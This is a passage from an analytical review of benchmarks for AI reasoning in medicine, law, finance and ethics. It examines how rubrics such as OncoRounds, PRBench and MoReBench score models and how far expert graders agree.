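Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases, asking new questions at each stage of a case. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early differential diagnosis. Medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*.

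Jiang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of premature closure, which means settling on one diagnosis while others are still possible. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how models update their judgements. The questions change from stage to stage, so a model could score badly on the differential and well on the final diagnosis even if it revised its judgement at the right moments. A model could also get those scores if it had the right diagnosis from the start and made no use of the test results.

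Rao and colleagues combined the results into one number, called PrIME-LLM. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes it as the area of a polygon that represents accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning. One can picture five spokes, with a model's accuracy in each area marked along a spoke and the marks joined up. On a regular five-spoke chart, the area as a share of the maximum is the average of the products of neighbouring accuracies:

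score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that is perfect in four areas and scores 0 in the fifth gets 0.60, although its average accuracy is 0.80. The polygon therefore penalises a serious weakness more than an average does, a little like the caps for critical criteria. Oddly, the score also depends on the order of the spokes. An otherwise perfect model with two zeros gets 0.40 if they are on neighbouring spokes and 0.20 if they aren't.

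### When the model has to ask

In all of these tests, someone else decides which finding comes next, but doctors have to decide that for themselves, which takes skill. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) built a test of this skill called OncoRounds, which they describe in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. A specialist in blood cancers invented 20 difficult cases, many about patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Seven other specialists reviewed three cases each.

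Each case follows a patient over three rounds, from a first outpatient visit through a hospital stay to the full pathology and genetic results. At each turn, the model either requests one piece of information or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini compared each part with the reference answer and voted on whether it was correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). Their marks agreed well with those of the specialist who wrote the cases (weighted κ of 0.80). A model's overall accuracy is the average of its percentage scores for diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment.

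Of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 40.2%. The average was 56.3%. Every model was weakest on the differential, where the average was 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for diagnosis and 58.8% for treatment. The models also asked for less and less:

| Round | Average number of requests | Share of available information obtained | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
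| 1. Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| 2. Hospital stay | 4.2 | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| 3. Full pathology and genetics | 1.8 | 25.7% | 51.2% |

Models that obtained more of the information tended to be more accurate (correlation R = 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by failing to gather information, not by lacking medical knowledge. The correlation fits that conclusion but can't establish it, because more medical knowledge would also help a model request the right information. Giving the same models all the information at once would be a more direct test.

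The evidence that models kept their early mistakes is also mixed. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were not fully correct, 66% were still not fully correct in the third round. But of the 307 that were fully correct, 51% also lost full marks by then, largely because the standard had risen. In one case, models correctly diagnosed a bone marrow disorder in the first round and correctly changed this to acute myeloid leukaemia in the third, but lost marks for not giving the full subtype and risk category. The study's categories counted these models as having deteriorated, even though they had updated their diagnosis. The missing detail does matter, because it can affect the choice of treatment.

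No doctors attempted the cases, so it is unclear how a good haematologist would score. Braitsch and colleagues compare the models' errors to those of novice clinicians, but they base this comparison on earlier literature about novices.

### Good traces and wrong answers

Seventeen of the 32 models produced full reasoning traces. Braitsch and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade these 1,008 traces on R-IDEA, the 10-point scale for admission notes, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 50. The traces averaged 8.22, and 91% scored at least 6, the threshold for high-quality reasoning. Two of the three models with the highest scores were also Claude models, so the grading may be biased towards them.

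The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how these scores relate to accuracy. According to its abstract, the traces scored high but were "decorrelated from accuracy". But its results section reports a positive correlation between models' R-IDEA scores and their overall accuracy (R = 0.56, p = 0.02). The discussion presents this as a sign that better reasoning contributes to better diagnoses.

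The correlation of 0.56 in the results is the figure to rely on. It is moderate, with R-IDEA scores accounting for about 31% of the variation in accuracy between models (0.56²). With only 17 models, the estimate is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The abstract seems to refer instead to the gap between a high average for reasoning and a mediocre one for accuracy. That gap doesn't show how closely the two are related, since a class can average 82% in one exam and 56% in another while the same students come top in both.

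The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show whether a given model's diagnosis is more likely to be correct in the cases where its trace is better. A doctor reading a trace would want to know this.

In this test, a model can score high on R-IDEA and still give the wrong diagnosis. A model that requests one result and stops can write a clear summary, rank several diagnoses and cite findings for each. R-IDEA has no points for requesting the genetic test that the model skipped. The grader's list of reasoning errors also left out incomplete investigation, because another part of the study measured it, and the grader found errors in only 9% of traces. Braitsch and colleagues consider incomplete investigation the most important problem, but someone who read only the traces would have missed it.

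By contrast, researchers scored the final diagnosis in Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which *Science* published in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

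Unlike OncoRounds, this study includes a human comparison, and its outcome is much easier to mark than a differential or a trace. It also provides some evidence that an AI system can gather information, although MAI-DxO and the models in OncoRounds worked on different cases under different rules. A system that asks for the wrong tests will often miss the diagnosis, so the final answer partly reflects the quality of the questions. But a system that guessed the disease correctly at the start and ignored every later result would get the same mark as one that revised its diagnosis after the decisive biopsy result.

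## Law, finance and ethics: questions with more than one defensible answer

Competent people can study the same facts and disagree about whether a bank chose the best warning signs for a cash shortage, or whether climbers should abandon an expedition because a teammate seems unwell. No test can settle these questions the way a biopsy can settle a disagreement about a diagnosis. A rubric that awarded points for only one conclusion would fail some competent answers, so it has to reward how well a response supports the conclusion it reaches.

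### Assigning a side or leaving it open

The simplest solution is to ask a question that assigns a side. In the New Hampshire case from PRBench, a client faces a wiretapping charge for filming a police officer. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer would argue opposite positions, but the question comes from the defence lawyer, so the rubric can give 8 points for saying that the charge will probably be dismissed. A defence lawyer who expected the judge to refuse to dismiss it would lose those points, however good their reasons.

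The sample finance task leaves more open. A bank wants to survive a market shock without selling assets in a hurry, and must keep this ratio above a legal minimum:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

Treasurers can reasonably choose different warning signs, so one criterion gives 10 points for any three numerical triggers, such as the bank using more than a set amount of its same-day credit. Three useless triggers would also earn the points. Another criterion, worth 9 points, partly addresses this by requiring the response to say that the triggers were chosen by working back from the point of failure.

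Akyürek and colleagues sort PRBench's criteria into 11 categories, of which four apply to both fields, four only to law and three only to finance. These five have the most to do with how a response supports its conclusion:

| Category | Field | What it covers | Example from the sample rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal accuracy | Law | Finding the right law and stating it correctly | People have a right to film police working in public, within reasonable limits |
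| Application of law to the facts | Law | What that law requires or permits in this case | The officer could not expect privacy while working in the client's driveway |
| Procedural correctness | Law | Deadlines, documents and local rules | Seek dismissal if the indictment does not allege a knowing mental state |
| Process transparency and auditability | Finance | Formulas, steps and sources that let another professional check the work | Says whether each measure raises liquid assets or reduces outflows |
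| Handling uncertainty | Both | Assumptions, clarifying questions and alternative scenarios | States at least five key assumptions, such as which currencies the bank needs |

The first two categories separate knowing a rule from using it. A response could correctly describe the right to film the police without ever connecting it to the driveway. Handling uncertainty matters most when experts disagree. If a treasurer states how much the bank can borrow against its bonds, a colleague who prefers another plan can tell whether they disagree about the facts or the strategy.

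### Scores in law and finance

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models on PRBench, which they published in November 2025. The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, or 0.39 and 0.37 on the "Hard" subsets. The models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice. Scale Labs, which publishes Scale AI's leaderboards, lists process transparency, handling uncertainty and "domain-specific diligence" as weaknesses of all the models tested at the time.

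Akyürek and colleagues also write that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. They do not count how often this happened, and the category averages can't show it, because a low average for transparency could just as well come from responses with wrong conclusions.

Models with similar overall scores had different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the top four models overall but did very well at following instructions. GPT-5 led on handling uncertainty, and Grok 4 Fast led by a wide margin on disclosing legal risks and ethical limits. The differences were larger within specialties. On criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16, so a law firm choosing a model for tax work would learn little from the overall legal score.

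Web access did not reliably improve scores. It raised o3's score on the hard legal tasks from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models whose scores fell tended to rely on outside sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

Scores have risen since then. In early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale Labs' leaderboards in both law, with 61.2 out of 100, and finance, with 59.5. These scores seem to cover the full sets of tasks, because GPT-5 Pro's legal score of 49.9 matches the 0.50 that led in 2025.

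Newer models do not always score higher, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1 in law, about six points less than GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.0, compared with 58.8 for Fable 5.1, which ran at a higher reasoning setting. Length may be one reason, since PRBench's formula favours responses that cover more points and a newer model may write more concisely. The leaderboard does not report length, so a lower score isn't good evidence of worse legal reasoning. The gains are also hard to interpret, because the tasks and rubrics have been public since 2025 and developers could have trained on them. The leaderboard also has no current scores by category, so it is unclear whether models have become better at showing their work or handling uncertainty.

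### Moral dilemmas without a marked verdict

In ethics, no client decides which side to argue. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person. In the rest, it has to decide for itself, for example as a chess tutor whose best students have become too dependent on its hints. Most dilemmas end with a choice between two actions.

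The experts had to keep their rubrics as neutral as possible between moral theories. Each criterion also had to be general enough that most good responses would meet it, whatever their line of argument. A second expert reviewed every rubric and could remove criteria that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. If a rubric favoured one action, the reviewer was supposed to consider whether it also covered the arguments against that action.

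In one dilemma, a research expedition in the Himalayas has one chance this season to collect data that might improve treatment for lack of oxygen. Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing mild confusion and slow reactions. Maya, a physiologist and Alex's friend, thinks she can monitor the symptoms while the team goes on. The leader has minutes to decide whether to continue.

The rubric has 20 criteria. It gives 3 points for stating either conclusion clearly and 3 for explaining how the reasoning supports it. It subtracts 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct and 3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya.

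This neutrality can allow dangerous advice to score well. Confusion at high altitude can be a sign of brain swelling, for which the standard advice is to descend immediately, so a doctor who specialises in mountain medicine might not consider the case a dilemma. The rubric has no criterion for this risk, and a well-organised argument for continuing to the summit could get full marks.

### How the moral reasoning scored

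The weights run from −3 to +3. The scoring works like PRBench's min-normalised version, so a response also earns points for avoiding negative criteria. The formula printed in the paper would reward a response for meeting negative criteria, which contradicts the paper's description and is probably a mistake. In the Himalayan rubric, the positive weights add up to 45 and the negative ones to −6, so a blank response would score 6/51, or 12%.

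Chiu and colleagues concentrated on reasoning traces, although they also scored final responses. An automated grader checked traces from 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. The experts had assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Average satisfied | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% | 53% | 32–69% |
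| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13% | 54% | 32–71% |
| Logical process | How the considerations interact and why they matter | 24% | 48% | 27–65% |
| Helpful outcome | The options and their implications | 16% | 50% | 27–71% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81% | 72–86% |

Chiu and colleagues attribute the high score for harmlessness to developers' emphasis on preventing harm. The format of the criteria probably contributed too. Both harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan rubric are negative, so even a blank response would satisfy them. This makes the 81% average for harmlessness hard to compare with the other averages.

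A bigger problem with the comparison between models is that the grader read the full trace for open models such as Qwen3, but usually read a generated summary for closed models such as Gemini. Gemini models had the lowest scores on every dimension except harmlessness. In the chess case, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a criterion about weaker independent thinking leading to worse tournament results. Chiu and colleagues say the model did not recognise this link, but the link may have been left out of the summary.

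A trace may also be only a plan for an answer, with the recommendation saved for the final response. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome. In one trace, it wrote that it should provide a balanced analysis with practical solutions, but it did not say what those solutions were. Across the 14 models, scores for traces and final responses had a correlation of only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

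Whether larger models do better at ethical reasoning on this benchmark also depends on how heavily the scoring penalises length. Chiu and colleagues compared five model families, and in each one a small or medium-sized model scored highest. They then divided each model's score by its average output length in thousands of characters, so a model that averaged 2,000 characters had its score halved. After this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

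Chiu and colleagues also assigned models a side in ethics, telling them to reason according to one of five moral theories. They used 30 dilemmas for each theory, and experts wrote criteria that followed it. Models averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology, which rules out acting on principles that one couldn't consistently want everyone to follow. They averaged 64.8% for utilitarianism, which favours the action with the best overall consequences. They scored lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) and on David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

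The paper calls this "partiality" towards certain theories. But the models were told which theory to use, so the scores measure how well they applied each theory, not which one they favour. Each theory also had its own dilemmas and criteria, and some sets may have been harder than others.

### Two tests of the rubrics

Chiu and colleagues tested their rubrics on arguments of known quality, which few rubric writers do. Six experts each took some of 30 dilemmas and wrote three arguments of around 500 words for each one. The three arguments were meant to resemble the work of a middle-school pupil, a college student and a trained philosopher, and all defended the same randomly assigned conclusion. The automated grader's scores differed significantly between the three levels.

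This is good evidence that the rubrics can detect thin reasoning. However, for the weakest argument, the writers were told to ignore important considerations and people affected by the decision, which are the omissions the criteria are designed to catch. The test did not include an argument that covered every consideration but had a foolish conclusion.

For the second test, five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. These scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.53 for the first group's best arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

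The averages can't establish that, because biases in individual rubrics could cancel out. Suppose the Himalayan rubric gives an extra 0.2 to arguments for turning back, and the chess rubric gives an extra 0.2 to arguments for fewer hints. If the first group defends turning back and keeping the hints, while the second defends the opposite conclusions, each group gets one bonus and the averages are equal. We would expect this sort of cancelling because the conclusions were assigned at random. A better test would measure the gap between the two sides' scores within each dilemma, whichever side scored higher.

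Philosophers who were trying to write excellent arguments earned only a little over half of the available points. The length limit probably explains part of this, because the average rubric has 23 criteria, which are hard to cover in 500 words. A model that scores 60% may therefore not be doing badly.

### The case that the rubrics underrated models

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench* made models look much worse than they are. Their first objection is that the philosophers' task was to list everything a good analysis might include, while the models' task was to write one analysis, which would reasonably leave some things out.

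To make the comparison fairer, Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. They then used the original study's automated grader to check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's rubric, counting each point according to its weight.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric | Score for the model's ordinary response |
| --- | --- | --- |
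| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

All seven models could list far more of the philosophers' considerations than they included in an ordinary response. A low score for a response is therefore weak evidence that a model can't identify what matters in a case.

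But the small models' results are a reason for caution about how much this test measures. Llama 3.1 8B, an old model with 8 billion parameters, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps listing moral considerations is easy, or perhaps the grader accepted vague matches. A broad criterion about "the interests of everyone affected" could seem to cover many of the philosophers' specific points. Grading a model's rubric for one dilemma against the philosophers' rubric for an unrelated one would show how many matches come from such broad criteria.

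Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made, a ratio of 2.26. They chose dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio could be higher on other dilemmas.

Many of the models' extra points were about how to write a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, framing the dilemma in a balanced way and suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers might not count such advice as moral considerations. Most of it falls in the category they call "practical wisdom or framing", and the ratio drops to about 1.6 without that category. The models also had more unique points about deception and dignity, while the philosophers had more about careers, institutions and general duties.

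### Rewriting the philosophers' criteria

The second objection is that the philosophers broke their own rule that each criterion should fit most good responses. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and propose rewrites for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the rewrites. This process changed 44% of the criteria.

The Himalayan rubric may show the problem, because it gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, while the dilemma only describes Alex as the most reliable one. A response could analyse the risk to the team very well without mentioning Alex's strength.

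With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models on their ordinary responses rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, with each model gaining between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose trace summaries had scored badly in the original study, had the highest score before and after the change. This makes it more likely that its earlier low scores reflected the summaries and not its moral reasoning.

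The higher scores are unsurprising, since a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. They show that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but whether the new wording is fairer depends on what it removed. Another Himalayan criterion requires the response to consider that if Alex, the strongest climber, is getting ill, the others may be in danger too. A hypothetical general version might be "considers the risk to the rest of the team". More good responses would meet it, but so would responses that never inferred the others' risk from Alex's condition. Removing a detail can turn a test of reasoning into a test of whether a response mentions a topic, as with the BNP criterion for the heart patient.

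The judgement that 44% of the criteria were too specific also comes from language models. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three that Zhu and Lazar compared, and a panel of philosophers might have kept many of the criteria it changed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models being scored, though rewriting the criteria didn't raise either model's score by an unusual amount.

On the rewritten rubrics, Gemma 3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0%, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take results like this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well. Alternatively, the rewritten rubrics may be too easy to separate good reasoning from mediocre. The arguments that Chiu and colleagues collected could help to decide between these explanations. If those written in the style of a middle-school pupil also scored near 90% on the new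 rubrics, the rubrics would have lost much of their value.

### Listing considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar make a strong case that the original scores don't show that models overlook most of what matters in a moral dilemma. Their evidence is much weaker on whether models can weigh those considerations, which they count as a separate part of moral reasoning. A model can list the danger to Alex, the value of the research and Maya's opinion without having a sensible view of which should prevail. Zhu and Lazar say the rewritten scores also support the claim that models can weigh considerations, but they accept that the current rubrics can't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from those considerations.

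The original rubrics have the same limitation, at least in the Himalayan case. Seven of its criteria are labelled "logical process", which is meant to cover how considerations interact. All seven require the response to note a possible consequence or concern, such as lost funding or damage to someone's reputation, but none requires it to explain why one consideration should count for more than another. A separate criterion requires the response to weigh at least two competing values, but a response might meet it with one sentence saying that both are important.

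A better criterion might be "explains why the danger to Alex does or does not outweigh the value of the research". A response could then reach either conclusion but would have to justify it. Graders would have to judge whether the justification was good, which is harder than checking whether a response mentions a topic.

Pairs of cases, like those in *MamaBench*, could avoid some of that difficulty. Suppose that in a second version of the dilemma, Alex could no longer walk in a straight line. Philosophers might still disagree about the original case, but almost all would agree that the new fact strengthens the argument for turning back. A model that gave the research as much priority as before would have listed the danger without weighing it.

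## How far experts agree

Lawyers and philosophers often disagree about questions that have no single correct answer. Doctors also disagree a great deal, even about illnesses whose cause a laboratory later identifies. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to grade one of the first medical AI programs.

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics using rules based on specialists' knowledge. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave it ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty and three less experienced people prescribed for the same patients, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that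 one of the prescribers was a program.

The judges accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, a higher share than for any human prescriber. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The judges therefore rejected nearly half the decisions of their peers, three of whom were qualified to be judges themselves. MYCIN's 65% would have looked poor without the human scores for comparison.

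In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the judges had chosen penicillin too, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. Whether MYCIN passed would therefore have depended on which judge wrote the rubric.

The judges' ratings also differed from the results of a simpler test, which checked whether the drugs covered the microbe causing the illness. The Stanford specialist with the lowest rating never missed a treatable microbe, while the one with the highest rating missed one. The judges may have had good reasons, since a doctor should also cover other likely microbes and avoid unnecessary drugs. Yu and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones.

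### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two experts give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts each mark the same 100 criteria:

| | Expert B: met | Expert B: not met | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A: met | 82 | 7 | 89 |
| Expert A: not met | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

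They agree on 86 of the 100. But each says "met" 89% of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. They would both say "met" on 0.89 × 0.89, or 79.2%, of the criteria and both say "not met" on 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the experts cover:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

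Here κ is (0.86 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.3. It is low because the experts rarely agree about failures. Of the 18 criteria that at least one expert marked as not met, they agreed on only four. If they had agreed that 43 criteria were met and 43 were not, raw agreement would still be 86%, but κ would be 0.72.

This happens in real data too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people classify political texts for 14 tasks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to κ but works for more than two graders. In four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45.

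Physicians grading medical answers can agree more closely when the question is narrow. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians whether models' short answers to 200 exam-style questions were correct. The average κ between pairs of physicians was 0.61, though having a reference answer probably helped them agree. They agreed less about whether the questions were easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of only 0.21, so a benchmark's "hard" label may reflect only the opinion of the person who assigned it.

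### The intraclass correlation

Basic κ is a poor fit for ratings from 1 to 5, because it treats a 4 and a 5 as just as different as a 1 and a 5. Researchers usually report an intraclass correlation for such ratings:

ICC = variance between responses / total variance

This measure has several versions. Suppose one grader gives three responses 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version gives 1, because the graders see the same differences between responses, while the absolute agreement version gives 0.67, because the first grader scores every response a point lower.

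The version also depends on whether a study will use one grader's score or an average of several. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, a large set of medical benchmarks, had 20 clinicians rate 56 model outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity. At least two clinicians rated each output. The researchers put each clinician's scores on a common scale, to remove differences in strictness, and then calculated:

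ICC = (mean square for cases − mean square for error) / mean square for cases

The mean square for cases reflects how much the average score varies from one output to another, and the mean square for error reflects how inconsistently the two clinicians score the same outputs. Agreement averaged 0.43 across pairs of clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.59). The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), reports the same average.

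The ICC of 0.43 is the reliability of two clinicians' average score. For one clinician, the usual conversion gives 0.43 / (2 − 0.43), or about 0.27, even after the adjustment for strictness. But an ICC can be low when clinicians' scores are close. If nearly all the outputs deserved a 4 or a 5, there would be little real variation to detect, and one-point differences would be enough to lower the ICC.

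### Agreeing on a criterion and agreeing on a mark

Independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as valid. But when Akyürek and colleagues had two experts mark responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, the experts' agreement (κ) was only 0.589.

The first figure measures agreement on whether a criterion belongs in the rubric, and the second measures agreement on whether a response meets it. Two treasurers might both accept that a good plan "states at least five key assumptions" but disagree about whether a passing remark that the markets will stay open counts as one.

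The 93.9% figure is also not corrected for chance, and κ would not give a useful correction. Because a rubric's author implicitly approves all of its criteria, the agreement expected by chance would also be 93.9%, and κ would be zero however sensible the reviewer was.

Rubrics by different experts can rank the same responses differently. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians' rubrics for the same case were used to rank the same ten outputs of an AI system called Hyperscribe. In three of the experiments, the typical agreement between two clinicians' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics put about 70% of the pairs of outputs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the order of outputs hardly matters when they are almost equally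 good.

Here are the figures for agreement on responses, along with a rough estimate for HealthBench that I explain below:

| Benchmark | What the experts judged | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoReBench | Whether a response to a moral dilemma meets a criterion | κ | 0.75 |
| MedQADE (the German questions) | Whether a short medical answer is correct | Average κ | 0.61 |
| PRBench | Whether a response in law or finance meets a criterion | κ | 0.59 |
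| MedHELM | Quality of medical text, from 1 to 5 | ICC | 0.43 |
| HealthBench | Whether a health response meets a shared criterion | κ (estimate) | 0.36 |

*MoReBench* had two experts mark three models' responses to 100 dilemmas. Many of the criteria test whether a response identifies a relevant consideration, and philosophers can agree on that while disagreeing about what the person facing the dilemma should do. The table therefore does not show that philosophers agree about ethics more than doctors agree about medicine.

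Agreement also depends on which responses are graded. MedQADE includes answers from weak models, the worst of which got only 17.8% right, and obvious errors are easy to agree on. PRBench's two models were both strong, so more of the decisions may have been close. Pooling criteria that nearly every response meets with criteria that almost none meets also raises κ, because graders agree on these obvious cases, even if they agree no better on the difficult ones.

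Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each went through the same ten scenarios with doctors and two AI systems. The rankings from the two sets of encounters agreed fairly well on case-specific rubrics (tau of 0.545 to 0.915) but poorly on some broader ratings, such as how clearly the doctor or system explained things. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the conversations, since each actor had their own. Still, the result supports writing narrow criteria where possible.

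### What divides physicians on HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas made the most detailed study of why experts disagree about models' responses. They analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made using HealthBench's shared criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which makes κ roughly 0.36.

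In a statistical model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion, differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither term explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% means that physicians differed little in how lenient they were overall. They could still disagree about individual responses, because two physicians who each pass 77% of responses may pass different ones. But the small difference in leniency suggests that removing a few harsh or generous graders would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

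They also describe MedHELM's ICC of 0.43 as substantially higher than their 2.4%, but the two figures aren't comparable. MedHELM's figure is about variation between responses, so higher is better, whereas the 2.4% is the share of variation that comes from graders, which should be low.

The 15.8% mostly reflects that responses meet some criteria more often than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the disputes, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Medical specialty also explained little, and none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference.

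Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, relative to none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

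Missing context roughly doubled the share of cases that physicians disputed, from 13.2% to 28.0%. The odds of a dispute, which are the chance of a dispute divided by the chance of no dispute, rose from 0.15 to 0.39, a factor of 2.55.

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to how much physicians agreed, perhaps because those who don't know which treatment is best can still agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unsettled. They find it harder to agree when a patient leaves out an age or a symptom, because each physician may imagine a different patient.

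The comparison does not prove that adding the missing facts would settle the disputes. The odds ratio of 2.55 matches the raw percentages, so it does not account for differences in the criteria applied to each kind of conversation. Criteria about seeking context had the highest dispute rate of any theme, at 30.0%, while those about hedging had the lowest, at 19.2%. If criteria about seeking context applied more often to conversations with missing facts, they could explain part of the effect. A better test would add the missing facts to half of the conversations and have physicians grade both halves with the same criteria.

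Borderline responses are another likely source of disputes. Two groups of physicians made 82,500 matching decisions for *ClinConsensus*, and the difficult ones often involved responses that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. Physicians may disagree about whether to give credit for something a response only implies.

### What the leftover can show

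The 81.8% left over includes real differences in quality between responses as well as unexplained disagreement, because the model had no term for the response. If one response tells a patient to call an ambulance, another doesn't, and every physician marks them accordingly, that variation is part of the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas nonetheless describe the figure as noise in the physicians' judgements.

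The published figures allow a rough split of the 81.8% into disagreement between physicians and differences between cases. When two physicians disagree on a case, one gives a 1 and the other a 0, which is a variance of 0.5. They disagree on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 62% of it comes from physicians giving the same case different marks. A little over 2 points of that is leniency, which leaves about 60. The remaining 22 points or so of the 81.8% are differences between cases that the physicians agreed on.

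No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from these data how much of the 60% is stable. A physician might always take a stricter view of a particular kind of response, which Borgohain and Mariathas, following Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, call pattern noise. Or the physician might grade the same response differently at another time, which they call occasion noise. Occasion noise could be large. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at slides with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

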